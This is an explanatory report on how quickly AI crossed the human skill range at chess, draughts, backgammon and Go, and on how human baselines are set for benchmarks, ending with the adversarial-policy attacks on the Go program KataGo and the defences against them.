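# How fast AI has crossed the range of human skill in narrow domains

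## What does it mean for AI to cross the human skill range?

AI has overtaken people at many narrow tasks, but the time this took has varied enormously. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress, estimated that computers took around 50 years to go from beginner level to better than every human player at chess, and more than 30 years at Go. For sorting photographs into categories, it estimated three years. Some recent crossings look faster. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) and found that AI had repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years.

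These figures measure different distances, which explains part of the contrast between half a century and a year. The chess figure runs from a beginner to above the world champion, and the photograph figure runs from an untrained person to a trained one. Many of the recent figures start higher. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, the best model initially scored 39% and experts scored 65%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year, but that year excludes the time machines took to reach 39%, and it ends at the score of a group of experts, not of the best scientist alive.

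### The range and its milestones

The human skill range at a task runs from the performance of a beginner who knows the task to that of the best person in the world. The crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top. The usual unit is calendar years, but hours of training or amounts of computation can also be used, and they give very different answers.

Six milestones help to time a crossing. The chess figures below are ratings of playing strength from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

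| Milestone | Meaning | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| First working program | Does the whole task, however badly | Plays a complete game |
| Beginner | Knows the task and little more | About 800 |
| Typical adult | Has no special training | No agreed figure; the average player has about 1500 |
| Trained expert | Has years of practice or a professional qualification | About 2200 |
| Best person | Leads the world at the task | 2882, the highest human rating on record |
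| Reliably superhuman | Beats the best people consistently, under stated conditions | A rating clearly above the best person's, on a common scale |

The typical adult is the hardest of these to pin down. The 1500 in the table is for the average chess player, and most adults don't play chess. *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an essay on how to define general AI, describes the same problem with programming. It argues that beating "most humans" is not well defined because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks, and that experts make the better yardstick. That seems right for the top of the range, but timing a crossing also requires defining the bottom. AI Impacts has asked for two timings, one from the worst performance to average skill and one from average skill to superhuman. Ellis took up that request in an independent project.

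Some researchers prefer to mark the upper end of the human range with a percentile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a level from earlier work by Morris and colleagues, at which a system matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is a high bar for a general system but a modest one for a single game, since a system at the 99th percentile of 100,000 skilled players would still rank below about a thousand of them.

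### Elo ratings and Go ranks

Chess has a scale that covers nearly the whole range. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings matters: it predicts the expected score, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. If the stronger player leads by d rating points, that player's expected score per game is

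E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. For a lead of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018 and E is about 0.98, so the weaker player should score fewer than two points in 100 games.

The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table instead, which gives 0.76 and 0.99 for the same two gaps. An older FIDE handbook text, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table. After each event, FIDE calculates the change in a player's rating by subtracting the expected score from the actual score and multiplying the difference by a factor K, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400. Real games follow the curve only roughly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* examined a sample of 836 games with a gap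 of exactly 400 points and found that the favourites scored 88.2%, compared with 92% in FIDE's table.

A rating has meaning only within its pool, the group of players who have met one another directly or through shared opponents. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would leave every predicted result the same. This makes it hard to date when chess programs (engines) passed people, because people earn their ratings against people and engines earn theirs mostly against other engines. AI Impacts dated superhuman chess to 2006 by comparing the engine Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, with Garry Kasparov, rated 2851 on the human list. On a common scale, a lead of 51 points would give Rybka an expected score of about 57%. But the lead would disappear if the engine list rated players of the same strength 51 points higher than the human list did,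 and we can measure that mismatch only from games between people and engines.

An engine's rating also depends on both the program and the machine it runs on. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* points out that the Swedish list tests engines on the hardware of their day. The list's 1984 leader ran on a 4 MHz processor, and its 2020 leader ran on a 3.6 GHz one.

The rules of a rating pool can also affect ratings. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games against opponents rated 2250 or less. FIDE at that time treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so each win still raised his rating. It has since dropped that rule for players rated 2650 and above. Under the new rule, a 2650 player gains nothing by beating a 1900 player, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped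 the 400 point rule*.

A 200-point Elo gap predicts the same score between two players anywhere on the scale, but it need not reflect the same difference in ability or effort. In July 2015, 5,323 active players had FIDE ratings between 2200 and 2299, and only 44 had 2700 or more, which suggests that points are much harder for people to gain near the top.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimated that each doubling of hardware added 30 to 60 Elo points to chess algorithms of the time. At that rate, gaining 200 points takes between ten and a hundred times as much hardware, and the next 200 points require the same multiple again. Steady Elo gains over the years can therefore require steeply rising effort. The full human range, about 2,080 points from beginner to record holder, is made up of many smaller gaps. The Elo formula converts it to odds of about 160,000 to 1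 in the record holder's favour, but nobody has tested those odds in actual games.

Go beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then climb through the amateur dan grades to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan scale, which goes up to 9. The top ranks seem to be closer together in strength than the lower ones (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), so one rank is not a fixed unit of strength.

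### How researchers make a human baseline

Most tasks have no rating list, so researchers create a human baseline, which is the score a specified group of people gets on the same tasks as the machine. They recruit participants, explain the task, perhaps let them practise, set a time limit and decide which tools to allow. Then they score the answers and combine them into one number, which may be an average, a majority vote or the best attempt. Each of these choices can change when AI appears to overtake people.

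Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the choices behind SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the best systems had beaten the human baseline in six. For most of the ten, people had answered only 100 test questions per task, in one case 3% of the test set, while the systems answered all of them. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for one task nobody had published it. That task involves judging whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, and people scored 81.8 on it, compared with 89.6 for the best system. An 18% error rate on yes-or-no judgements seems more likely to reflect inattention or a faulty answer key than the limit of human reading.

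Declerck and colleagues found faulty answer keys. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks as true that washing your hair with it is bad. A human who answers sensibly loses the point, while a system trained on similar items can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key. SQuAD1.1, a test of reading comprehension, had a different flaw. Its makers scored human performance by treating one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the truth, so a harmless difference in wording could count as a human error.

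Some shortcuts in measuring human performance raise the human score. Most of the SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, and five people voting will usually do better than one of them alone. Declerck and colleagues concluded, with suitable caution, that the evidence established neither that machines had superhuman language understanding nor that people were still better.

Tools and time can matter more than any of this. Margondai and colleagues describe a medical study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the leading agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents, so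 whether AI had crossed the expert level depended on the time limit.

Some newer baselines are set more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing and time limits as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a much higher standard than a hurried crowdworker's attempt, though still some way below the best person in the world.

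*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build working software agents. For its human baseline, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and were allowed to use an AI coding assistant. The baseline therefore measures the performance of a person with AI help. That may well be the more useful comparison for present-day work, but it cannot be used to determine when AI passed an unaided person.

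Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that "human level" changes with the sample of people tested. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues propose a scale based on the whole world population, in which a task's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of all people who would succeed at it. With the base B set to 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Nobody has tested the world population, so they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples. They checked the method by predicting the results of whole groups of test-takers from subgroups, which requires less extrapolation than predicting the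 results of all humanity.

Better reporting would be an easier improvement. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, AI developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers who ran no human comparison should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

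Even a careful human baseline covers only the tasks in the benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and graded the results blind. Models matched those professionals soon after GDPval's release, but Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* found that the economic effects were still limited.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

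People call a system superhuman on different grounds, and the weakest is that it won a match. A short match between two equal players will often have a winner, so AI Impacts does not conclude from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov that the computer was the stronger player overall.

A higher rating is better evidence because it rests on many games, provided that the rating pools are comparable. Where no common rating exists, one can sometimes compare players through a chain of opponents. The Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasoned that the later version would win more than half its games against Ke Jie if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against him. The Elo formula gives the same threshold because odds multiply along the chain, and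 11 to 89 times 89 to 11 is even odds. The argument assumes that an advantage over another program carries over to games against a person.

Winning under all conditions is a much stronger claim, and it can be false even when a model has a high rating. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), the model o4-mini-high had a programming contest rating in the top 11.8% of human entrants. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of problems, while people in the same rating band did so on 56.2%, so its rating must have come from a smaller number of very good results. It also tended to do better in short contests than in long ones.

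The last standard is that AI must beat humans at equal cost. ALE-Bench notes that AI systems can try more candidate programs than any human contestant realistically could. Costs are also easy to undercount. Margondai and colleagues object that the widely repeated claim of models doing GDPval tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper leaves out the human work of specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into a larger job.

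The most workable definition lies between these. It counts a system as superhuman at a task when the system is reliably better than the best people under stated conditions. Winning a single match is not enough, but the system does not have to win at every time limit or at equal expense. For chess, the date is 1997 if the criterion is the match and 2006 if it is the rating.

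## How long did chess and the older board games take?

Computers took somewhere between 40 and 56 years to cross the human range at chess, depending on the start and end dates used. The start date is the less certain one. AI Impacts uses 1957, the approximate date of Alex Bernstein's program, which was probably the first to play a complete game. It gives that program a beginner's rating of about 800, a figure taken from a graph in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998). AI Impacts could not find a source for the figure, and Moravec's caption gives the date as 1956, not 1957.

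L. Stephen Coles drew a different curve in *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, with some machine already rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts was puzzled that the graph dated from 2002 but seemed to treat 1993 as the present. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the article first appeared in 1994, which explains the mismatch. Coles's line rises by 40 points a year and reaches about 2820 in 1997. Its early ratings are still doubtful, because extending the line back to 800 gives roughly 1946, before any computer could play a complete game.

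### From beginner to grandmaster

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast in 1957 that a computer would beat the world's best chess player within ten years. According to *Chess and Informatics*, programs could beat club players by the end of the 1960s, but not masters. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet a group of AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet, defeating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. His one loss was the first game a computer had won against a master.

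Cray Blitz became the first machine with a master's rating (2200) in 1981, and Ken Thompson's Belle soon followed. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* notes that these ratings were provisional, a label the United States federation applies to ratings from 25 games or fewer. In 1988 Hans Berliner's HiTech, from Carnegie Mellon University, passed 2400. Deep Thought, also from Carnegie Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen and earned a rating of 2552, above the 2500 required for the grandmaster title.

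If these ratings are taken at face value, chess programs took 24 years to gain the 1,400 points from beginner to master, and another 25 years to gain the 700 points from master to Rybka's 2902 in 2006. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from an unsourced graph, a national federation and a list of engines. But the last third of the range clearly took much more than a third of the time.

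### How the programs chose a move

Chess programs of this period relied on tree search. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on to some depth, measured in plies (one ply is a move by one side). At the end of each line, an evaluation function scores the position. Regan gives typical piece values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The program then adjusts the total for factors such as piece mobility and king safety.

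Minimax is the rule for working back from these numbers to a move. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, so a move's value is the lowest number among the replies to it. The program plays the move with the highest value.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and each final position has a score for how good it is for White. The program works through the table of scores from left to right and from top to bottom.

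| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | skipped | skipped | at most 2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Black would answer A with the reply worth 3, so White can count on 3. The first reply to B is worth only 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less there. A is already better, so the program skips B's other two replies. It then finds that C is worth 4 and plays it, after evaluating seven positions instead of nine. If it had looked at C first, it would have ruled out A and B after one reply each, for a total of five evaluations.

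In a deeper tree, the program keeps two running bounds. Alpha is the score its own side has secured so far, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit it to. The program drops any line whose value falls outside these bounds.

Alpha-beta search reduces the work more at greater depths. A typical chess position has between 30 and 40 legal moves. With 36 legal moves per position, a full search to depth d evaluates 36^d positions, while alpha-beta with good move ordering evaluates about 6^d. At ten plies, that reduces the count from 3.7 quadrillion positions to about 60 million.

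Search depth mattered because a program that looks one ply further finds captures and checkmates that its opponent misses. Early computers could evaluate about 500 positions a second, or 90,000 in the three minutes available for a tournament move. According to *A short history of computer chess*, this was enough to search only three plies and play like a novice, and searching a fourth ply required a machine thirty times as fast.

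Thompson measured the value of search depth by playing versions of Belle with different depth limits against one another. Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points, although a later experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond seven plies. Coles similarly reported gains of up to 250 points per ply at first and about 100 above master level.

Each extra ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, so hardware that speeds up exponentially adds plies, and therefore rating points, at a steady rate. Moravec estimated that the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold over forty years. At a factor of six per ply, that is about nine extra plies. At 200 points each, they would add 1,800 points, and Moravec's graph rises by about 1,900. The close match is partly coincidence, because later plies added fewer points and the programs also improved in other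 ways.

Specialists disagreed at the time about how much deeper search would improve chess programs. Berliner and colleagues concluded from their self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's designers projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed much further, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judged that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts.

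### Deep Blue and the matches after it

Deep Blue descended from Deep Thought, which grew out of a one-person student project begun in 1985, according to Hsu in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. IBM took over the project in 1989. Deep Blue lost its first match against Garry Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, then won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, using 480 custom chess chips. Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed the win to search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, as well as raw speed.

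To get more information from the six games of the rematch, Regan used a later engine to rate the moves instead of the results. On this measure Deep Blue played at 2850 in 1997, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov at 2585, give or take 260. Kasparov's figure for the 1996 match, which he won, was almost the same at 2610, so the ratings are little evidence about his form in 1997. They therefore give little support to the view, repeated in Coding Horror's *Chess*, that he was the better player and defeated himself.

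The matches that followed are more informative. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with both Deep Junior and Fritz X3D in 2003. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that his two opponents ran on commercially available machines. Despite the draws, he thought computer superiority had only ever been a matter of time. The statistician Jeff Sonas, however, doubted that computers would ever consistently beat the best players.

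Engines then began winning matches against humans instead of drawing them. They took 16.5 of 24 points at two events in Bilbao in 2004 and 2005. Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5 in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik by 4 to 2 in 2006.

### Counting the years

AI Impacts counts 49 years for chess, from 1957 to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed Kasparov's. The Swedish association that rated Rybka had adjusted its list to human ratings several times, so the comparison did not rely on engine games alone. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records seven reductions to the list's ratings between 1985 and 2000, totaling roughly 280 points.

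The last reduction, of 100 points in 2000, delayed the date when a program passed Kasparov's 2851. The leading program at the end of 2002 was rated 2759. Without the reduction, it would have been rated 2859 and would have passed Kasparov four years before Rybka did. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* interprets the same list differently and concludes that Shredder 9 had passed human level by 2005, although that program's rating of 2808 was still below Kasparov's best.

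| Start | End in 1997 (Deep Blue's match) | End in 2002 (list without the last reduction) | End in 2006 (Rybka) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 (Moravec's 800) | 40 years | 45 years | 49 years |
| About 1950 (Coles's curve) | 47 years | 52 years | 56 years |

The right-hand column is the best supported, because the matches of 2005 and 2006 give the same date as the ratings. Of the two starting points, 1957 seems better because that year's program could play a whole game. So AI Impacts' figure of 49 years seems about right, though the start and end dates could each be off by several years.

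### People and engines together

Even after engines were winning these matches, people could still find moves that engines missed. A program that searches to a limited depth can't detect benefits that come after that depth. This is called the horizon effect. Programs reduced it by following captures and checks until the position became quiet, but slow manoeuvres remained a problem. A player could therefore aim for positions where the outcome depended on a long plan.

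This worked best in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation permits engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time preferred a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a certain draw. Edwards won by choosing a different endgame, whose winning plan was too deep for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new opening move he found himself and then checked by computer.

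Freestyle tournaments allowed the same combination at ordinary playing speeds. *The Rise and Fall* quotes Kasparov's conclusion from them that a weak player with a machine and a better process is superior to a very powerful machine alone. The best statistical evidence is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from eight freestyle events, held between 2005 and 2008, with 849 by engines alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to judge the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors. Agreement with Stockfish is only a proxy for winning, and some of the engine games had longer time limits.

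Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, says the human contribution stopped mattering around 2021, when engines with neural networks became widely available. He took the title with only two wins. One came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from an opponent's withdrawal, according to a participant in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*. In another game of that final, Edwards spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn, a plan he believed no computer would find, but he only drew.

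Participants in the discussion disagreed about what this showed. Some thought people still helped by telling the engine which lines to examine, while others thought they now only introduced mistakes. Draws cannot settle the question, because both players have engines, and even a useful human adviser might be unable to break down a perfect defence. One participant proposed testing this directly by having 100 correspondence players face the top three engines, with a cap on computing time per move. Without a test like this, we can only roughly estimate when people stopped being useful to the engine, probably between 2017 and 2023.

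avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reports a prediction by the writer Gwern Branwen that no such partnership stays useful for more than ten years. Chess seems to have lasted a little longer than that, counting from the freestyle events of 2005. None of this moves the crossing itself to the 2020s, however. A person who can improve an engine's play may still have no chance of beating that engine alone.

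### Draughts and backgammon

Progress in draughts (checkers) was similar but took slightly less time. Christopher Strachey's program first ran in 1951. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a better one on television in 1956, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) tentatively dates beginner-level play to that demonstration. The evidence is better than for Bernstein's chess program, since Jonathan Schaeffer wrote in a later history that Samuel's program easily beat novices. In 1962 it also beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM promoted as a former state champion, although he did not win that title until 1966.

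The upper end is 1994, when Schaeffer's program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games, then Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer and Chinook took the title. That was about 38 years after 1956. The match is well documented, but six draws show only that Chinook was close to the best player. AI Impacts took most of its dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies there and warned that the data were somewhat unreliable. The firmest date in the history of draughts is 2007, when Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

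Backgammon is usually said to have taken about two decades, ending in the early 1990s with TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself. This is the least certain of the three figures because it depends on which early program counts as a beginner, and because TD-Gammon's rank among the best players is hard to establish. Dice decide many individual games, so a short match is even weaker evidence of strength in backgammon than in chess.

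## Was the leap in Go as sudden as it looked?

Until October 2015, no computer program had beaten a professional Go player without a handicap. Five months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. But Grace's history for AI Impacts dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017, so programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill.

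Both accounts are accurate, but the short one covers only the professional end of the range, which is narrow. Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board at the start. One stone offsets a difference of about one amateur grade. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that a professional grade is worth only a third of a stone, so the professional scale from 1 dan to 9 dan spans less than three stones. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reports that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. At that rate, they would have gone from the weakest professionals to the strongest in about three years without any breakthrough.

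### The programs before AlphaGo

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 for a thesis on pattern recognition. AI Impacts could not establish how well it played. The ratings data from the following decades is also poor, because programs rarely entered human tournaments. If programs reached beginner level between 1968 and 1987, they took between 30 and 49 years to cross the range of human skill.

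Early Go programs relied on hand-written rules. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs, played handicap games against trainee professionals in their early teens, who were rated about 6 dan. Grace used the handicaps to track progress and found that programs improved unevenly, by an average of a little under one stone a year. The handicap at which they could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall over another three years. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games with an 11-stone handicap, which suggests a strength of around 6 kyu.

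From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs. Alpha-beta search had worked in chess, where the earlier example assumed 36 legal moves per position, but a Go position has about 250. Even with perfect move ordering, a ten-ply search would have to evaluate about a trillion positions in Go, compared with about 60 million in the chess example. Go programs also had no good way to score positions, since Go has no equivalent of counting pieces.

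### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted from 2006, scores a position by playing games from it to the end. Before each move, the program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in its search tree. At each position it picks the move with the best total of past results and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
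2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. From there it plays a fast, partly random game to the end, called a rollout, and records the winner.
4. It uses the result to update the average for every move along the path.

The program then plays the move it has visited most often. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the rule AlphaGo used in the first step. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result so far and u is proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability assigned to the move before any search, and N is the number of visits.

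Suppose move A has an average of 0.55 after nine visits and a P of 0.4, while move B has an average of 0.50 after one visit and a P of 0.3. If u equals P/(1 + N), A's total is 0.55 + 0.04 = 0.59 and B's is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, so the program tries B. If B's average stays at 0.50 for two more visits, its total falls to 0.575 and the program returns to A. The search therefore concentrates on promising moves without abandoning the others too early.

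More computing power helped again because it allowed more simulations. Grace found that doubling it added about 100 Elo points, although the gains shrank with each doubling. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that the program Zen19 rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan, the level of a strong amateur, in 2012 on KGS, an online Go server.

### What the neural networks added

AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two kinds of neural network. The policy network takes the board as a 19 × 19 image and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games on KGS, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. These probabilities are the P in the rule above, so the search spends most of its time on moves a strong player might consider.

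DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. But the original network worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a more varied set of good moves, while the improved copy concentrates on a single best one.

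The stronger copy was still useful for training the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind had it play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. An earlier attempt with complete human games had failed because successive positions are so similar that the network memorised the results. The value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the stronger copy and needed 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a fast rollout. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that lacked one of the components.

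AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in October 2015. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. In the match, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### How many years was the leap worth?

DeepMind rated AlphaGo and its rivals in tournaments between programs, with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with roughly one amateur rank on KGS. At the earlier pace of one rank a year, the number of ranks in the last column of this table is also the number of years of progress each version was worth. The later ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

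| Program | Main result | Elo rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) | Best earlier program in the tournament | 1929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Won 494 of 495 games against other programs | 2890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo Fan, many machines | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3144 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3739 | 7.9 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games against top professionals, January 2017 | 4858 | 12.7 |
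| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, 2017 | 5185 | 14.2 |

On this measure, the leap to the Fan Hui match equaled about five years of progress, and the leap to the Lee Sedol match about eight. Handicap games support the single-machine figure. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, which amounted to three free moves under the tournament's unusual rules. Those moves are worth about three ranks, and the 77% score adds nearly one more, for a total gap of about four ranks.

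The leap looks much smaller when measured in human grades. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS, and computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur. That leaves only three stones, or three years, between the best older programs and the best people. The site warns that its grades come from rating systems that differ considerably, so the true gap could well be larger.

The Elo figures probably err in the other direction. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions would be unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. But those matches provide few human games to support the top of the scale. Converting ratings to ranks also becomes doubtful there, because the top grades are closer together than the amateur ones.

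Three to eight years of progress at the usual pace is therefore a reasonable estimate for the leap to March 2016. The leap took longer than the five months between the two matches, because Go programmers began to take up deep neural networks in late 2014. Counting from then, it took about a year and a half, so progress was two to five times as fast as usual.

The speed-up looks even smaller if we start from 2012, when Zen19 was at 5 dan. At a stone a year, programs would have reached 9 dan, roughly the level of the best professionals, in early 2016. AlphaGo Lee was therefore close to the long-run trend when measured in human grades, though about five ranks ahead of it when measured in Elo. Even in human grades it looked sudden, partly because other programs had gained only about one rank since 2012.

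Better hardware accounts for some of the gain. AlphaGo Fan ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and it rated about 250 points above the single-machine version, which had 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. Rival programs were also using neural networks to improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reports that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, and that a program by Facebook researchers had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach 5 dan. Even without AlphaGo, the strongest programs might have reached professional level within a few years.

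The following year's progress was at least as striking. Master, which came ten months after AlphaGo Lee, was rated 1,119 points higher, and by then programs were surpassing the best human players. Much of this gain seems to have come from better neural network design. Among networks trained on the same data, using a deeper type (a residual network) added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

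### Why superhuman play dates from 2017

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is weaker evidence of a sudden leap than it seems. A player facing an equally strong opponent would still win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players, which places them below 3,685. AlphaGo Lee, the version that played the match, was rated 3,739, so it may have been only slightly better than they were.

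AI Impacts bases its date of 2017 on the chain of results described earlier, which links Ke Jie to the AlphaGo version that beat him in May, and that version to its successor, AlphaGo Zero. The argument works if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie. Google DeepMind (2017) identifies the May version as Master, which had already won 60 out of 60 online games against leading professionals. Its true winning rate against those opponents was very probably above 95%, so the 11% condition is easily met. The online games are better evidence than the chain of results, and they support the same year.

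### Defeats by weak opponents

Five years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat superhuman Go programs without playing Go well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes their attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's weights.

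Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

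The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people at that setting. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

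KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary eventually won none of 50 games against an updated version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a variation of the same attack to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move. Each gain in win rate took more computation than it had in the original attack, so they think that much more defensive training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require more computation than is practical.

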